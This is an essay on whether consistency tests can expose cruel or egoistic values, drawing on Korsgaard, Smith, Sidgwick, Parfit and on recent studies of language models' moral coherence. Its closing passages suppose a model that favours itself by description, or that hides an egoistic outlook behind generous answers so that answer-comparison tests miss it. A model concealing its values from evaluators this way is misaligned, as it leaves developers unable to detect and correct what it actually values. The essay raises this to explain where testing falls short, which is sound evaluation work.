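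This test doesn't require knowing how the share performed, so Andrews and Sarkar were able to score forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead. They also found that irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. When they asked the model about all fourteen events in one query, nearly all the incoherence disappeared.

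These forecasts were about shares, so they are not evidence of how coherent the models' moral answers are. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar could establish this only by comparing forecasts with actual returns, and moral answers have no equivalent outcomes to check them against. They also note that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

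Training against a sure-loss test can produce coherence that is just as empty. In a single-author preprint, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models to avoid guaranteed losses on logically related claims. This greatly reduced contradictions between a model's confidence in a claim and in its negation, but half the runs collapsed into coherent answers that carried no information. Adding a calibration term solved the problem. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often things happen, so checking it requires the true answers, which a pure coherence test does not need.

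### Testing moral answers

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models' moral preferences were consistent. They gave each model pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. This produced 60 sets of 21 comparisons, one set for each combination of model, severity and order.

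In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's answers fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. Only 8 did so when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every comparison. Reversing the order of presentation, with the model and severity held fixed, changed the ranking, or the way the answers violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst wrong to ranking it as the second least bad. Averaging the answers across severities and orders hid this instability and made four of the five models appear to have a stable and fairly conventional ranking. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on.

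These are real faults. Someone who asks a model for moral advice shouldn't get a different answer because she mentioned one option first. But Wasson and colleagues don't assume that any particular ranking is right. A model that gave the opposite answer to every question, with the same probabilities, would get exactly the same scores, even though its reversed rankings might treat disloyalty as worse than maiming someone. Some consistency training objectives have the same symmetry. The tests also don't check whether the model would judge a case the same way if the people in it changed places, which universalizability requires.

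Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. They were responding to Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who reported that larger models have increasingly coherent preferences. Andrews notes that the same study found some of those models' goals unappealing. Ajayi and colleagues think it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so they tested whether models' preferences carry over to new ones. They took statements describing outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons across the seven versions without reasoning,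 and in 58.6% with it.

Caligula would fail this test. If the versions ranged from a treatment that slightly eases a painful disease to one that cures it, he would choose the statement less often as the treatment improved. He would fail because Ajayi and colleagues, with the help of two language models, had already decided which versions were better. If they also accepted preferences that ran steadily in the opposite direction, he would pass.

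## Kantian attempts to convict Caligula of inconsistency

A utility function describes what Caligula chooses, but not how he comes to choose it. Kantian philosophers think he goes wrong in how he chooses. They think anyone who acts for reasons, instead of simply following impulses, must already hold a value that is inconsistent with cruelty. If they are right, Caligula contradicts himself every time he decides to torture someone, even if his preferences are consistent with one another.

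### Korsgaard's four steps

Korsgaard made the best-known modern attempt to show that an outlook like Caligula's is inconsistent, in lectures she gave in 1992. They were published in 1996 as *The Sources of Normativity*, with comments from four critics and her reply. Her argument has four steps.

1. People who reflect need reasons. An animal, as Korsgaard describes it, acts on its desires without examining them, but a person can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. A father who feels like shouting at his son may catch himself and wonder whether he should. Once he has asked, the strength of the urge can't answer the question for him. He has to endorse the urge or reject it, and he has a reason to shout only if the urge withstands his scrutiny.

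2. Reasons come from identities that people value. To decide which urges to endorse, the father needs a principle, and Korsgaard thinks he gets it from his idea of who he is. She calls this a practical identity, a description under which someone values himself and finds his life worth living. He might think of himself as a patient parent or a good Christian. Some acts would betray that identity, which is what people mean when they say they couldn't live with themselves if they did such a thing.

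3. Valuing any identity commits a person to valuing his own humanity, which is roughly his capacity to act on reasons and decide what matters. Being a patient parent gives the father reasons only because he is a creature who needs some identity in order to act at all. He can then ask whether it matters that creatures like him live up to their identities. If he answers no, none of his identities can give him reasons, and as a reflective being he couldn't act. So he has to answer yes.

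4. Reasons are public. Someone who denies this treats reasons as a kind of private property, so that the father has his reasons and his son has different ones. Korsgaard replies that people share reasons in the way they share the meanings of words. If so, anyone who values his own humanity also has to respond to other people's.

Caligula can accept the first two steps without changing his plans. Korsgaard herself says that they don't establish any moral obligations. She takes Kant's categorical imperative to require only that a person act on some principle he can regard as a law. She distinguishes this from the moral law, which tells people to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow in a workable system of cooperation. An egoist and someone who always does what she most feels like doing both follow a law of a kind. "Make people suffer whenever you can" is a law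 too, and Caligula can value himself as a tormentor.

The claim about humanity is harder for Caligula to answer. Korsgaard takes it from Kant, who thought that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and concluded that we must take ourselves to be important. Korsgaard later restated it in *Valuing Our Humanity*, writing that when people treat what is good for them as worth pursuing, they express the value they necessarily place on themselves. Caligula might object that something can make other things valuable without having any value itself. A drought makes a farmer's well more valuable to her, but she needn't value the drought. His desires might likewise make suffering worth causing even if he attaches no importance to himself. Korsgaard could ask why he then goes along with his desires, and he could answer that there is no further reason. It isn't obvious whether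 that answer is adequate.

Gibbard replied to Korsgaard that a person can coherently value his own humanity and nobody else's. A Caligula of this kind would keep his mind sharp and resist anyone who tried to enslave him. His reasons would be agent-relative, meaning that their content refers to him. They would be reasons to protect *his* humanity, and he could have them without having any reason to protect his victims'. So Caligula can consistently reject the fourth step of Korsgaard's argument, unless she can show that reasons can't be private.

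Korsgaard considers the familiar argument that if I think my humanity turns my desires into reasons, then to be consistent I must think the same about yours. She finds versions of it in the work of Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth. She grants the usual criticism that consistency can make me admit that your desires are reasons for you, but can't make me share those reasons, so we might be at odds forever. She adds that even if the argument worked, it would show only that I have an obligation to myself to treat you well, whereas she wants to explain how I can have obligations to you. So Korsgaard agrees that this kind of consistency isn't enough to convict Caligula, and she also needs the claim that reasons are public.

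### Hearing the victim

Korsgaard defends that claim with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about private language. If a woman invents a sign, "S", for a sensation that she could never describe to anyone else, nothing could show that she had used it wrongly, because whatever seems to her to be S counts as S. But if she can't use the sign wrongly, she can't use it correctly either, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar. To call something a reason is to say that someone ought to act on it, and it must be possible for him to fail to do so. When a person gives himself a reason, his thinking self lays down a law that his acting self can disobey. If he can bind himself in this way, she argues, he must also be able to bind other people, and they must be able to bind him.

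The comparison supports less than she needs. As she points out, Wittgenstein's argument allows a person to have their own language, as long as someone else could in principle learn it. Caligula's reasons aren't private in the way the argument forbids, because he can explain to a prisoner why he has chosen fire, and the prisoner can understand him. Two bidders at an auction also understand each other's reasons for wanting a painting, but that doesn't give either of them a reason to let the other have it.

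Korsgaard also describes what happens when one person speaks to another. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring her and will probably feel that you need an excuse. Suppose a stranger is tormenting you and you ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" According to Korsgaard, he realises that he would not only dislike it but resent it, which means thinking that the other person ought to stop. He would think this simply because he is a person who objects, and since you are also a person who objects, the same reasoning implies that he ought to stop tormenting you. He could avoid this conclusion only by thinking something like "But then I am me, after all". Korsgaard says that this never really happens, because he would have to hear your words as mere noise.

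This is a good argument against most bullies, who do resent being bullied. Caligula can avoid its first step. If someone tortured him, he would hate it and fight back, but he needn't think that his torturer had any obligation to stop. He also listens closely to his victims' pleas, rather than hearing them as noise, because he can learn from them how much pain he is causing. Korsgaard holds that pain is the perception of a reason to change one's condition, and that the cries of people and animals express it. Caligula can agree that a screaming woman has such a reason, and he wants her to have one.

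In Korsgaard's other example, a student asks to talk to a teacher, who has a letter to finish and suggests three o'clock the next day. The student agrees. Korsgaard says it is natural to describe them as reasoning together and reaching a single decision. If reasons were private, each would have to work out a plan alone and announce it, and repeat this until the two plans happened to match. She asks why people who can share meanings shouldn't be able to share reasons. The example makes it plausible that they can. Caligula may share reasons with his guards when they settle the time of an execution, but Korsgaard has to show that he must also share them with the prisoner.

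### Cohen's Mafioso

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, one of the four critics in the 1996 book, objected to the idea that people bind themselves, because a man who makes his own law can repeal it whenever he likes. Cohen also described a Mafioso who lives by a code of honour and violence. The Mafioso values himself as loyal to the mob and ruthless to outsiders, so on Korsgaard's account he seems to have an obligation to kill when the code requires it.

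Velleman (2004), in *Willing the Law*, examines Korsgaard's answer to the objection that a person can repeal the laws he makes for himself. She said that he can't change his law without changing his mind, and can't change his mind without a reason. Someone who dropped his principles at every new impulse would never have made up his mind in the first place. Velleman thinks this isn't enough, because if people can create reasons by adopting principles, they can also create a reason to abandon one. He finds a firmer limit elsewhere in her theory. Most of a person's reasons consist of impulses he already has, endorsed by identities he already holds, and he can't change either on the spot.

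Korsgaard rejected the "easy way out" of saying that the Mafioso only feels obligated. She thought his obligations were real in a sense, because "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". But she thought they would not survive further reflection. If he asked why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If the rest of her argument works, this would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, and he would have to stop being a Mafioso.

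Velleman concludes that, on this theory, the Mafioso has genuine reasons to commit murder, but it is irrational for him to be the sort of man who has them. Velleman compares him to someone who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. That person may handle each decision well, but there is something irrational about holding on to both ambitions. Similarly, until he changes, the Mafioso may be acting on the balance of his reasons when he shoots a rival, even though he has good reason to become a different man. Velleman calls this position concessive Kantianism.

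*Deep Reflection* (2016) rejects the concession and defends Korsgaard's stronger claim that immorality is always irrational. It argues that both Cohen and Velleman overlook how often people act immorally because they haven't reflected enough. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) argues instead that immoralists reflect in the wrong way. On this account, proper reflection involves relating to others as equals, which immoralists can't do, so they aren't fully autonomous.

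Neither defence does much to show that Caligula is inconsistent. He makes no errors in reasoning, so more reflection would change his mind only if there were a sound argument for him to discover, and whether the argument about humanity is sound is the point in dispute. If proper reflection requires treating other people as equals, he doesn't reflect properly, but he can ask why he should reflect that way.

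Another problem is which standards the Mafioso would use when he reflects. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that Korsgaard can't adequately justify the critical resources people use to reflect on their identities. A Mafioso who judged himself by his own code might conclude that he had been too lenient with his victims.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on shared reasons. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) imagines a man who tortures a baby just for fun, knowing exactly what he is doing. David Hume thought that desiring something for its own sake could never be contrary to reason. Smith points out that if fun is all the man wants, then on Hume's view he might even be irrational to leave the baby alone. Smith instead proposes a form of constitutivism, the view that people's reasons follow from what it is to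 be an agent.

Smith begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's observation that some kinds of thing come with a standard for being good. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals without getting caught, but there is no such thing as a good pebble. Smith thinks agents have such a standard too. An agent is someone who can act on his beliefs to get what he wants, so an ideal agent is as good as possible at both knowing the world and realizing his desires in it. What is good, relative to a particular person, is whatever he would want for its own sake if he were ideal. So far, the argument allows Caligula to be an excellent agent, just as someone can be an excellent burglar.

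Smith then argues that the two abilities can conflict. Suppose a woman wants to believe that her missing brother is alive. If she is perfectly good at getting what she wants, she will believe it whether or not it is true, but if she is perfectly good at knowing the world, she will believe it only if it is true. To remove the conflict, Smith gives the ideal agent an overriding desire not to interfere with her ability to know the world. He argues that this desire makes her psychology more coherent, and that a more coherent agent is more ideal.

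Smith's argument applies to Caligula even if he has no wish to deceive himself, because Smith requires ideal agents to exercise their abilities across a wide range of possible circumstances, including ones where they have very different desires. Smith also considers a reply on Hume's behalf, that an ideal agent must live with some tension between the two abilities. He thinks we should accept this only if no extra desire would reduce the tension, and he believes he has found one that would.

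Someone who doesn't care whether she can think clearly tomorrow seems less than ideal today, so Smith next adds a desire to preserve this ability and not to interfere with her later use of it. The same applies to her ability to realize her desires, so she shouldn't act now to thwart desires she might have later, even if they differ from her present ones.

Finally, Smith says it would be ad hoc to limit these desires to the agent's own rational capacities. An ideal agent also wants not to interfere with other people's exercise of their rational capacities, and wants to help ensure that they have them. Torture interferes with that exercise because it frustrates one of the strongest desires a person can have and makes it hard to think about anything else. If Smith is right, Caligula lacks desires that full coherence requires, and he has a reason to stop torturing people.

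Caligula will reject this last extension, to other people. The desire not to deceive herself helped the woman because it stopped two of her own abilities from clashing. When Caligula drugs a stranger, none of his own abilities clash, and the stranger's confusion doesn't make Caligula's mind any less unified. Smith can reply that losing one's abilities tomorrow doesn't cause a clash today either, yet indifference to it still seems to be a defect. So anyone who accepts the extension to the future needs a reason not to extend it to other people as well. Caligula can say that his future self is still him. Many people would find that a natural place to stop, and Smith needs to do more than call it ad hoc to persuade them otherwise.

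Michael Bukoski argues that Smith's premises are indefensible, and that his account of reasons can't explain why the ideal agent's desires should matter to the rest of us. *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources* argues that Smith can answer both objections. Smith has kept to this approach. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he says that his earlier answer to whether people can criticise what someone desires for its own sake was wrong, and that the metaphysics of agency offers a more promising one.

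### Why be an agent?

Even if Korsgaard or Smith is right about what agency involves, Caligula can ask why he should care about being an agent. David Enoch raised this objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). A "shmagent", as Paakkunainen (2018) explains the term, lacks the features of agency from which constitutivists try to derive reasons, but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. A man bellowing in a choir might be told that nobody counts as a choir singer unless he tries to blend in with the others. He can reply that he must be doing something else, and keep bellowing. Caligula can likewise accept that he is a shmagent and go on treating his prisoners as before.

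The usual answer is that nobody can opt out of agency. As Garnett explains, Korsgaard argues in her later book *Self-Constitution* that whatever results from a choice is an action, so even choosing not to act is a way of acting. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is also already acting as one, because asking for reasons is what agents do. But being unable to stop doing something isn't obviously a reason to do it well. A conscript who can't leave the army, for example, may have no reason to be a good soldier.

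A constitutivist also needs an account of agency that is minimal enough to be inescapable but demanding enough to exclude cruelty. Caligula can't avoid making choices, forming beliefs and pursuing aims, but he already does all of this and is still cruel. If agency also includes valuing other people's humanity, or wanting not to interfere with them, then he seems able to escape it, since he lights his fires without any such concern.

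According to *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Velleman tries to make the demands of practical reason objective by tying them to the motive of understanding oneself, which he treats as part of the practical point of view itself. Perhaps every agent does have this motive, but Caligula would satisfy it very easily, because one aim explains everything he does.

Paakkunainen offers a different defence in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*. She argues that constitutivism isn't in trouble even if there is no reason to be an agent. This is plausible given how other roles work. A woman may have had no reason to become a parent, but she still has reasons to feed her child. The defence protects constitutivism as an account of where agents' reasons come from, but it helps against Caligula only if he is an agent in the relevant sense and being one gives him reasons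 not to torture people.

Philosophers on both sides have continued to work on the problem. Enoch's *Constitutivism* examines Smith's version separately because that version, if it succeeded, would be better placed than earlier ones to meet such objections. Enoch also explains that the general idea attracts people because it seems to offer an account of reasons, and perhaps morality, without any metaphysical mystery. Korsgaard has returned to Kant in *How We Can Be Free* (accepted by a journal in February 2025), which studies his attempts to find a foundation for the moral law in the *Groundwork* and the *Critique of Practical Reason*. She writes that the *Critique* has an unmistakable tone of excitement because Kant believed he had discovered something that shows we can be free.

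### Looking for the contradiction in a model

Even if Korsgaard's argument works, a language model could answer a thousand moral questions as Caligula would, and a program that compares the answers might find no inconsistency. The model's approval of cruelty would contradict a commitment it has by acting for reasons, but it might never have stated that commitment in an answer.

A developer could try to expose the inconsistency by asking the model whether its own capacity to act for reasons is valuable and whether anyone else's is. The answers might be yes to the first question and no to the second. These answers conflict only if whatever makes one agent's capacity valuable must also make every other agent's valuable. The developer could add that as a rule, but she would then be assuming the disputed step of Korsgaard's argument.

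The argument also applies only to agents. A pretrained model that predicts what a cruel person would write may not endorse cruelty or anything else. If it doesn't, it has no commitments to contradict. A model that makes plans and pursues goals is more likely to be an agent, but researchers can't tell from its moral answers alone whether it acts on reasons in Korsgaard's sense. They would have to study how it makes choices.

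A contradiction of this kind can last a long time, even in an agent. The Mafioso may kill for thirty years without asking why his honour matters. If a model were in his position, training that rewarded only agreement among its answers would give it no incentive to examine that question, because it could earn the full reward without resolving the contradiction.

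## Egoism without contradiction

Gibbard's Caligula escaped Korsgaard's argument by treating his own humanity as a source of reasons only for himself. The consistent egoist treats his own happiness the same way. Unlike Caligula, he has no wish to make other people suffer. Philosophers have been looking for a contradiction in this outlook for more than a century.

### Each for himself, or everyone for Ann

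Rational egoism is the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes it from psychological egoism, the claim that people only ever aim at their own welfare. A rational egoist can admit that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting unselfishly and still think he is making a mistake.

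If Ann is a rational egoist, she thinks she ought to look after herself and Ben ought to look after himself. If she is a cruder kind of egoist, she thinks everyone, including Ben, ought to look after her. The philosopher Brian Medlin called this cruder view individual egoism. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*, quotes Medlin's view that it is an indifference to morals, not a perverse morality.

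In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel wrote reasons as general principles, which makes the difference easier to see. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, each principle states a condition under which any person, p, has a reason to promote some event, A. The three outlooks then look like this:

- Rational egoism: if A will benefit p, then p has a reason to promote A.
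- The one-person version: if A will benefit Ann, then p has a reason to promote A.
- Universal benevolence: if A will benefit anyone, then p has a reason to promote A.

The condition in the rational egoist's principle refers back to p, so her reasons are agent-relative. Reasons are agent-neutral when the condition has no such reference, as in the principle of benevolence. The one-person version is also agent-neutral by this definition, since it gives everybody the same aim, but it contains a name. Universalizability requires a judgment about one case to hold for every case with the same general features, and being Ann isn't a general feature. Rational egoism contains no names, so it meets this requirement.

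A rational egoist may be a pleasant neighbour. If she broke her promises whenever it suited her, people would stop trusting her, and she would probably lose more than she gained. But this gives her a reason to help only those who can reward or punish her. If a stranger is drowning, and neither he nor anyone watching could ever do her any good or harm, she has no reason to make even a small effort to save him. She doesn't care about other people for their own sake, so her outlook is monstrous even if her behaviour usually looks decent.

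### Why Sidgwick could not refute the egoist

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick compared three ways of deciding what to do: following common moral rules such as telling the truth, pursuing one's own happiness, and pursuing everyone's happiness. He was a utilitarian, and he thought careful reflection showed these rules to be subordinate to the general happiness, but he could not find a similar argument against egoism.

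Sidgwick had an argument that would work on some egoists. Suppose Ann says that her happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", perhaps because nature designed her to seek it. Sidgwick can then point out that, from that point of view, her happiness is no more important than anyone else's equal happiness. To be consistent, she would have to count everyone's. But if Ann says only that she ought to take her own happiness as her ultimate aim, Sidgwick thinks the argument does not apply. He can show her that being kind will often make her happier, but then she will be kind only as a means to her own happiness.

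Sidgwick didn't think Ann was dodging the question. He wrote that it would go against common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Ann is concerned with the quality of her own life in a way that she isn't concerned with Ben's, and he didn't see how anyone could prove that this difference shouldn't determine her ultimate aim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism points out that utilitarians also accept that people are separate, with their own histories and memories, and still deny that this makes egoism reasonable. It also considers the objection that egoism is arbitrary. If Ann cares only about herself, we can ask what is so special about her, just as we would ask what is so special about blue eyes if she cared only about people who have them. "It will make me better off" sounds like a better answer than "they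 have blue eyes", but even if it isn't, a preference can be arbitrary without contradicting anything.

Sidgwick thought it self-evident that other people's happiness was as worthy of pursuit as his own, but he also thought it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, describes how this led Sidgwick to conclude that there is an irreducible "dualism of the practical reason". The two principles conflict when, for example, a doctor can save her patients in an epidemic only by risking her life. Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest generally coincide in a tolerable society, but that nobody could prove from experience that they always do. He considered whether a God who rewarded virtue might make them always coincide.

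Parfit (2016) later disagreed about how deep the conflict goes, claiming in *Conflicting reasons* that self-interested and impartial reasons can be compared, though only imprecisely, and that impartial moral reasons often decisively outweigh self-interested ones. If he is right, rational egoism is false, but that doesn't make it inconsistent. Only people who accept both principles, as Sidgwick did, face a conflict, and they could resolve it by giving up benevolence.

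### Moore on "my own good"

G. E. Moore thought egoism was self-contradictory. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks what someone like Ann could mean by "my own good". She can possess a house or a pleasure, but not the goodness of these things. So Moore argues that she must mean it is good absolutely that she has them. But then Ben has as much reason to help her get them as she has herself. If her happiness is the only thing she ought ultimately to aim at, it must be the only good thing there is. The egoist says the same about Ben's happiness and everyone else's, which implies that many different things are each the only good thing. Moore adds that Sidgwick's God couldn't remove this contradiction by rewarding virtue.

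The egoist can reply that "good for Ann" describes a relation between a thing and a person, and that what is good for Ann gives reasons only to her. Ann's happiness can then be the only ultimate aim for Ann while Ben's is the only ultimate aim for Ben, without contradiction, just as Leeds can be the only town where Ann lives while York is the only town where Ben lives.

C. D. Broad suggested a different reply. Ann can agree that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, no matter who has them, but say that each person is properly concerned only with their own. Broad noted that people who aren't egoists also separate what is good from what someone ought to promote. For example, a man who refuses to kill one person to save two may agree that two deaths are worse than one.

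Moore considered several things the phrase "for him" might mean, such as that the thing will belong only to him or that he desires it. He concluded that none of these meanings could save the egoist. But he also assumed that an action can be justified only by producing as much absolute good as possible, which a rational egoist denies. The contradiction follows from egoism together with that assumption, and Ann can reject the assumption.

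A related argument is more persuasive. When Ann burns her hand, her reason to pull it away seems to be how the pain feels, rather than the fact that it is hers. Ben's pain feels the same, so she seems to have a reason to end his as well. Rachels (2002) examines several arguments of this general kind, all of which appear in some form in Nagel's work, and finds that all but one "fail utterly". An egoist can consistently reply that her pain gives her a reason only because it is hers, though that may be hard to believe.

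### Two egoists and one dose

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same painful disease and only one dose of medicine, too little to share. According to rational egoism, Ann ought to take it and Ben ought to take it. They can't both do so, which looks like a contradiction. The encyclopedia's entry on egoism discusses a similar case, in which two people would each benefit from the last seat at a hockey game.

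Two propositions contradict each other when one is the denial of the other. The denial of "Ann ought to take the dose" is "it is not the case that Ann ought to take the dose", and the egoist never says that. The egoist makes one claim about Ann and another about Ben, and both can be true.

The two judgments would conflict if they were wishes, because Ann and Ben can't both take the whole dose. But Ann can believe that Ben ought to grab the medicine while hoping that he is too slow. Similarly, a poker player with a strong hand can think that her opponent ought to fold and hope that he doesn't.

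There would be a conflict here in standard deontic logic if everyone had the same ideal worlds, because Ann and Ben can't both take the only dose. The egoist can avoid this by giving each person a separate set of ideal worlds, so that Ann gets the dose in all of hers and Ben gets it in all of his. The egoist then can't say, from a neutral point of view, who ought to get the medicine, but she may not mind, since she doesn't think there is a neutral answer.

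People who aren't egoists make similar judgments. If two mothers each have a sick child and there is only one dose of medicine, many people would say that each mother ought to try to get it for her own child. They don't contradict themselves by saying so, even though only one mother can succeed.

### Recommending egoism to other people

Medlin argued in 1957 that an egoist who persuades other people to be egoists creates rivals for himself, so by his own principle he should usually keep quiet or persuade them of something else. Medlin also thought that an egoist who recommends egoism because it would make everyone better off is probably a utilitarian without realising it.

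Medlin's main argument depends on his view that ultimate moral principles don't state facts, and that people assert them to express their own attitudes and produce similar attitudes in others. On this view, an egoist who tells Tom, Dick and Harry to pursue their own interests is expressing a wish for Tom to come out on top and a lack of concern for Dick and Harry, but also a wish for Dick to come out on top and a lack of concern for Tom and Harry, and so on. These attitudes are incompatible. As Hauptli notes, Medlin called the egoist's principle inconsistent but not contradictory.

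The simplest answer is that advocating a view is different from holding it. A gambler who has found a way to beat a casino can believe it works without publishing it, and would be foolish to publish it because the casino would change its rules. Likewise, an egoist can believe that everyone has reason to pursue their own interests while telling his neighbours to be generous.

John Hospers argued that even a sincere advocate of egoism can be consistent. He can hope that Tom, Dick and Harry will each try to win, as a spectator might at a match, though he can't hope that each will win. Medlin's argument also doesn't follow from every kind of anti-realism. On Gibbard's account, if an egoist thinks that Ann and Ben each ought to take the dose, he plans to take it if he is in Ann's position and to take it if he is in Ben's. These plans are compatible, just as someone can plan how to bargain if he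 is buying a house and how to bargain if he is selling it.

Medlin's objection may still show that egoism can't be a *moral* theory, if people must be able to teach a moral theory and use it to justify themselves to others. Rational egoists can accept this, because they claim only to describe what people have reason to do.

### Nagel and the reality of other people

Nagel tried to show that an egoist doesn't fully accept that other people are real. Suppose Ann is holding a hot pan and judges that she has a reason to let go. In judging this, she accepts a justification for letting go, which can move her to do it. She can also describe the scene without saying which person she is: a woman called Ann is holding a hot pan. Nagel thought that if Ann really sees herself as one person among others who are equally real, she must be able to make the same judgment about this woman from an impersonal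 standpoint, without losing any of its content.

If Ann's reason is agent-relative, the judgment "Ann has a reason to let go" does seem to leave something out, because it doesn't commit anyone to wanting the pan dropped until Ann adds "and I am Ann". *Nagel's Internalism* quotes Nagel's description of a similar gap as "practical solipsism" (solipsism is the belief that only one's own mind exists), because the impersonal judgment doesn't include accepting a justification. To close the gap, Ann would have to think that the pain gives a reason to anyone who can help. Korsgaard summarises Nagel's conclusion as the view that if something is good for me, I must regard it as good absolutely that I have it. Her own claim that reasons are public would also close the gap.

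Ann can reply, as egoists usually do, that Ben's pain is as real as hers and gives him a reason to stop it, but doesn't give *her* one. She needs to say more only if judging that someone has a reason to do something commits her to wanting it done from every standpoint. That is a further premise about reasons, and it doesn't follow from the existence of other minds.

Nicholas Sturgeon criticised Nagel's argument in detail in 1974, and Nagel gave the argument up. According to *Action and Morality*, by the 1980s he no longer required all valid reasons to be agent-neutral (his earlier word was "objective"). Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to revive the argument with a thought experiment. A being knows every fact about everyone's experiences, including that Ann feels like Ann and Ben feels like Ben. If this being controlled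 everyone's actions, it would have no reason to make Ann favour herself. The being then jumps into Ann's mind. Thomas argues that it learns nothing by finding that it is Ann, since it already knew what being Ann was like, so it can't have gained a reason to favour her.

An egoist can agree that an impersonal being who knows all the facts learns nothing new. On her view, the being knew all along that Ann had a reason to promote her own happiness. It didn't share that reason because it wasn't Ann, just as a bank clerk can know about Ann's debts without owing anything. Thomas needs the premise that if Ann has a reason, the being would have it too, which is very close to saying that all reasons are agent-neutral.

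### Parfit on "I" and "now"

Sidgwick noticed that if an egoist can ask why she should give up her happiness for another person's, she can also ask why she should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in the future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit develops this into an argument that rational egoism, which he calls the Self-interest Theory, is an unstable compromise.

Egoism is a compromise in that an egoist may favour one person, herself, but not one time, the present. Suppose Ann is twenty-five and doesn't care about a pension. An egoist tells her to start saving because she will be better off over her whole life. Ann asks why that matters to her today. If the egoist says that a benefit counts equally whenever it comes, a utilitarian can add that it also counts equally whoever receives it. If he says instead that the pension will be *hers*, Ann can reply that she doesn't care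 about it *now*.

Parfit thinks this leaves two stable positions, morality and the present-aim theory. In its simplest form, the present-aim theory says that a person has most reason to do what will best fulfil her present desires. He argues that "I" picks out a person in the same way that "now" picks out a time, and that a theory should treat them alike. He says someone could charge the self-interest theory with "a kind of inconsistency" for treating them differently.

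Parfit also uses Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. According to the Self-interest Theory, the young man must give his future values the same weight as his present ones, even if he now finds them contemptible. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational.

The argument makes egoism look less natural, but an egoist contradicts herself only if she also accepts that "I" and "now" deserve the same treatment, and Parfit admits that the analogy between them holds only at a formal level. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, doesn't find egoism plausible, but he sees no reason why those who do should need a special argument for treating persons and times differently, since Parfit gives pain an importance he wouldn't give the smell of eucalyptus without arguing for that either. Adams concludes that the dispute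 depends on intuition.

Parfit's other argument concerns personal identity. Suppose surgeons put each half of Ann's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories and goals. It seems reasonable for her to care specially about both, but they are two people, so they can't both be Ann. Her concern must then rest on psychological connections such as memory, and she may have few such connections to the old woman she will become. An egoist can reply that an unbroken chain of overlapping memories is enough to justify special concern. Parfit needs a further claim about which connections justify it, and the egoist can dispute that claim.

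Even if egoism is unstable, an egoist who gives it up might not become kinder. She could adopt the present-aim theory instead. On its simplest version, Caligula has most reason to torture people because that is what he wants now. Parfit also describes a critical version that excludes irrational desires, but he could use it against Caligula only by showing that the desire to make others suffer is irrational.

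There are simpler reasons to reject egoism. H. A. Prichard observed that when he thinks he has a duty to help a drowning child, he doesn't think he has it because helping would benefit him. A. C. Ewing pointed out that an egoist must deny that the child's drowning, by itself, gives anyone else a reason to save her. Most people will find this denial much harder to believe than any premise in these arguments. But rejecting the denial is a judgment about what is right, so a developer who used that judgment to correct an egoistic model would be supplying a label.

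### Swapping the names

A developer without labels can still test whether a model's answers depend on who is involved. Suppose she asks the model about a case where Ann has the only dose of a medicine and Ben, who is sicker, asks for it. Nobody will find out what Ann does, and Ben can never repay her. The developer then swaps the names and asks again. Candid answers from three outlooks would be as follows.

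| Outlook | Ann has the dose | Ben has the dose | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ought to serve Ann | Ann should keep it | Ben should hand it over | No |
| Each person ought to serve himself or herself | Ann should keep it | Ben should keep it | Yes |
| Everyone's good counts equally | Ann should hand it over | Ben should hand it over | Yes |

The one-person version fails the test because the answer changes when only the names change. The developer has assumed that names make no moral difference, which few people would dispute. Rational egoism and universal benevolence both pass, although they lead to opposite advice.

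The test can miss even the one-person version. If the developer only asks about Ben and Carla, a preference for Ann won't show up. The developer would have to try many names, perhaps including the model's own and that of the company that made it. A model could also favour Ann by description, such as "the person who owns the lighthouse". If the owner of the lighthouse has the dose in both versions of the question, swapping the names won't change the answer.

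A rational egoist might also avoid giving candid answers. As Medlin's objection suggests, he often does better if other people are generous, so he may recommend generosity to Ann and to Ben. His answers would then match a benevolent person's, and a test that only compares answers couldn't distinguish the egoist from the benevolent person.

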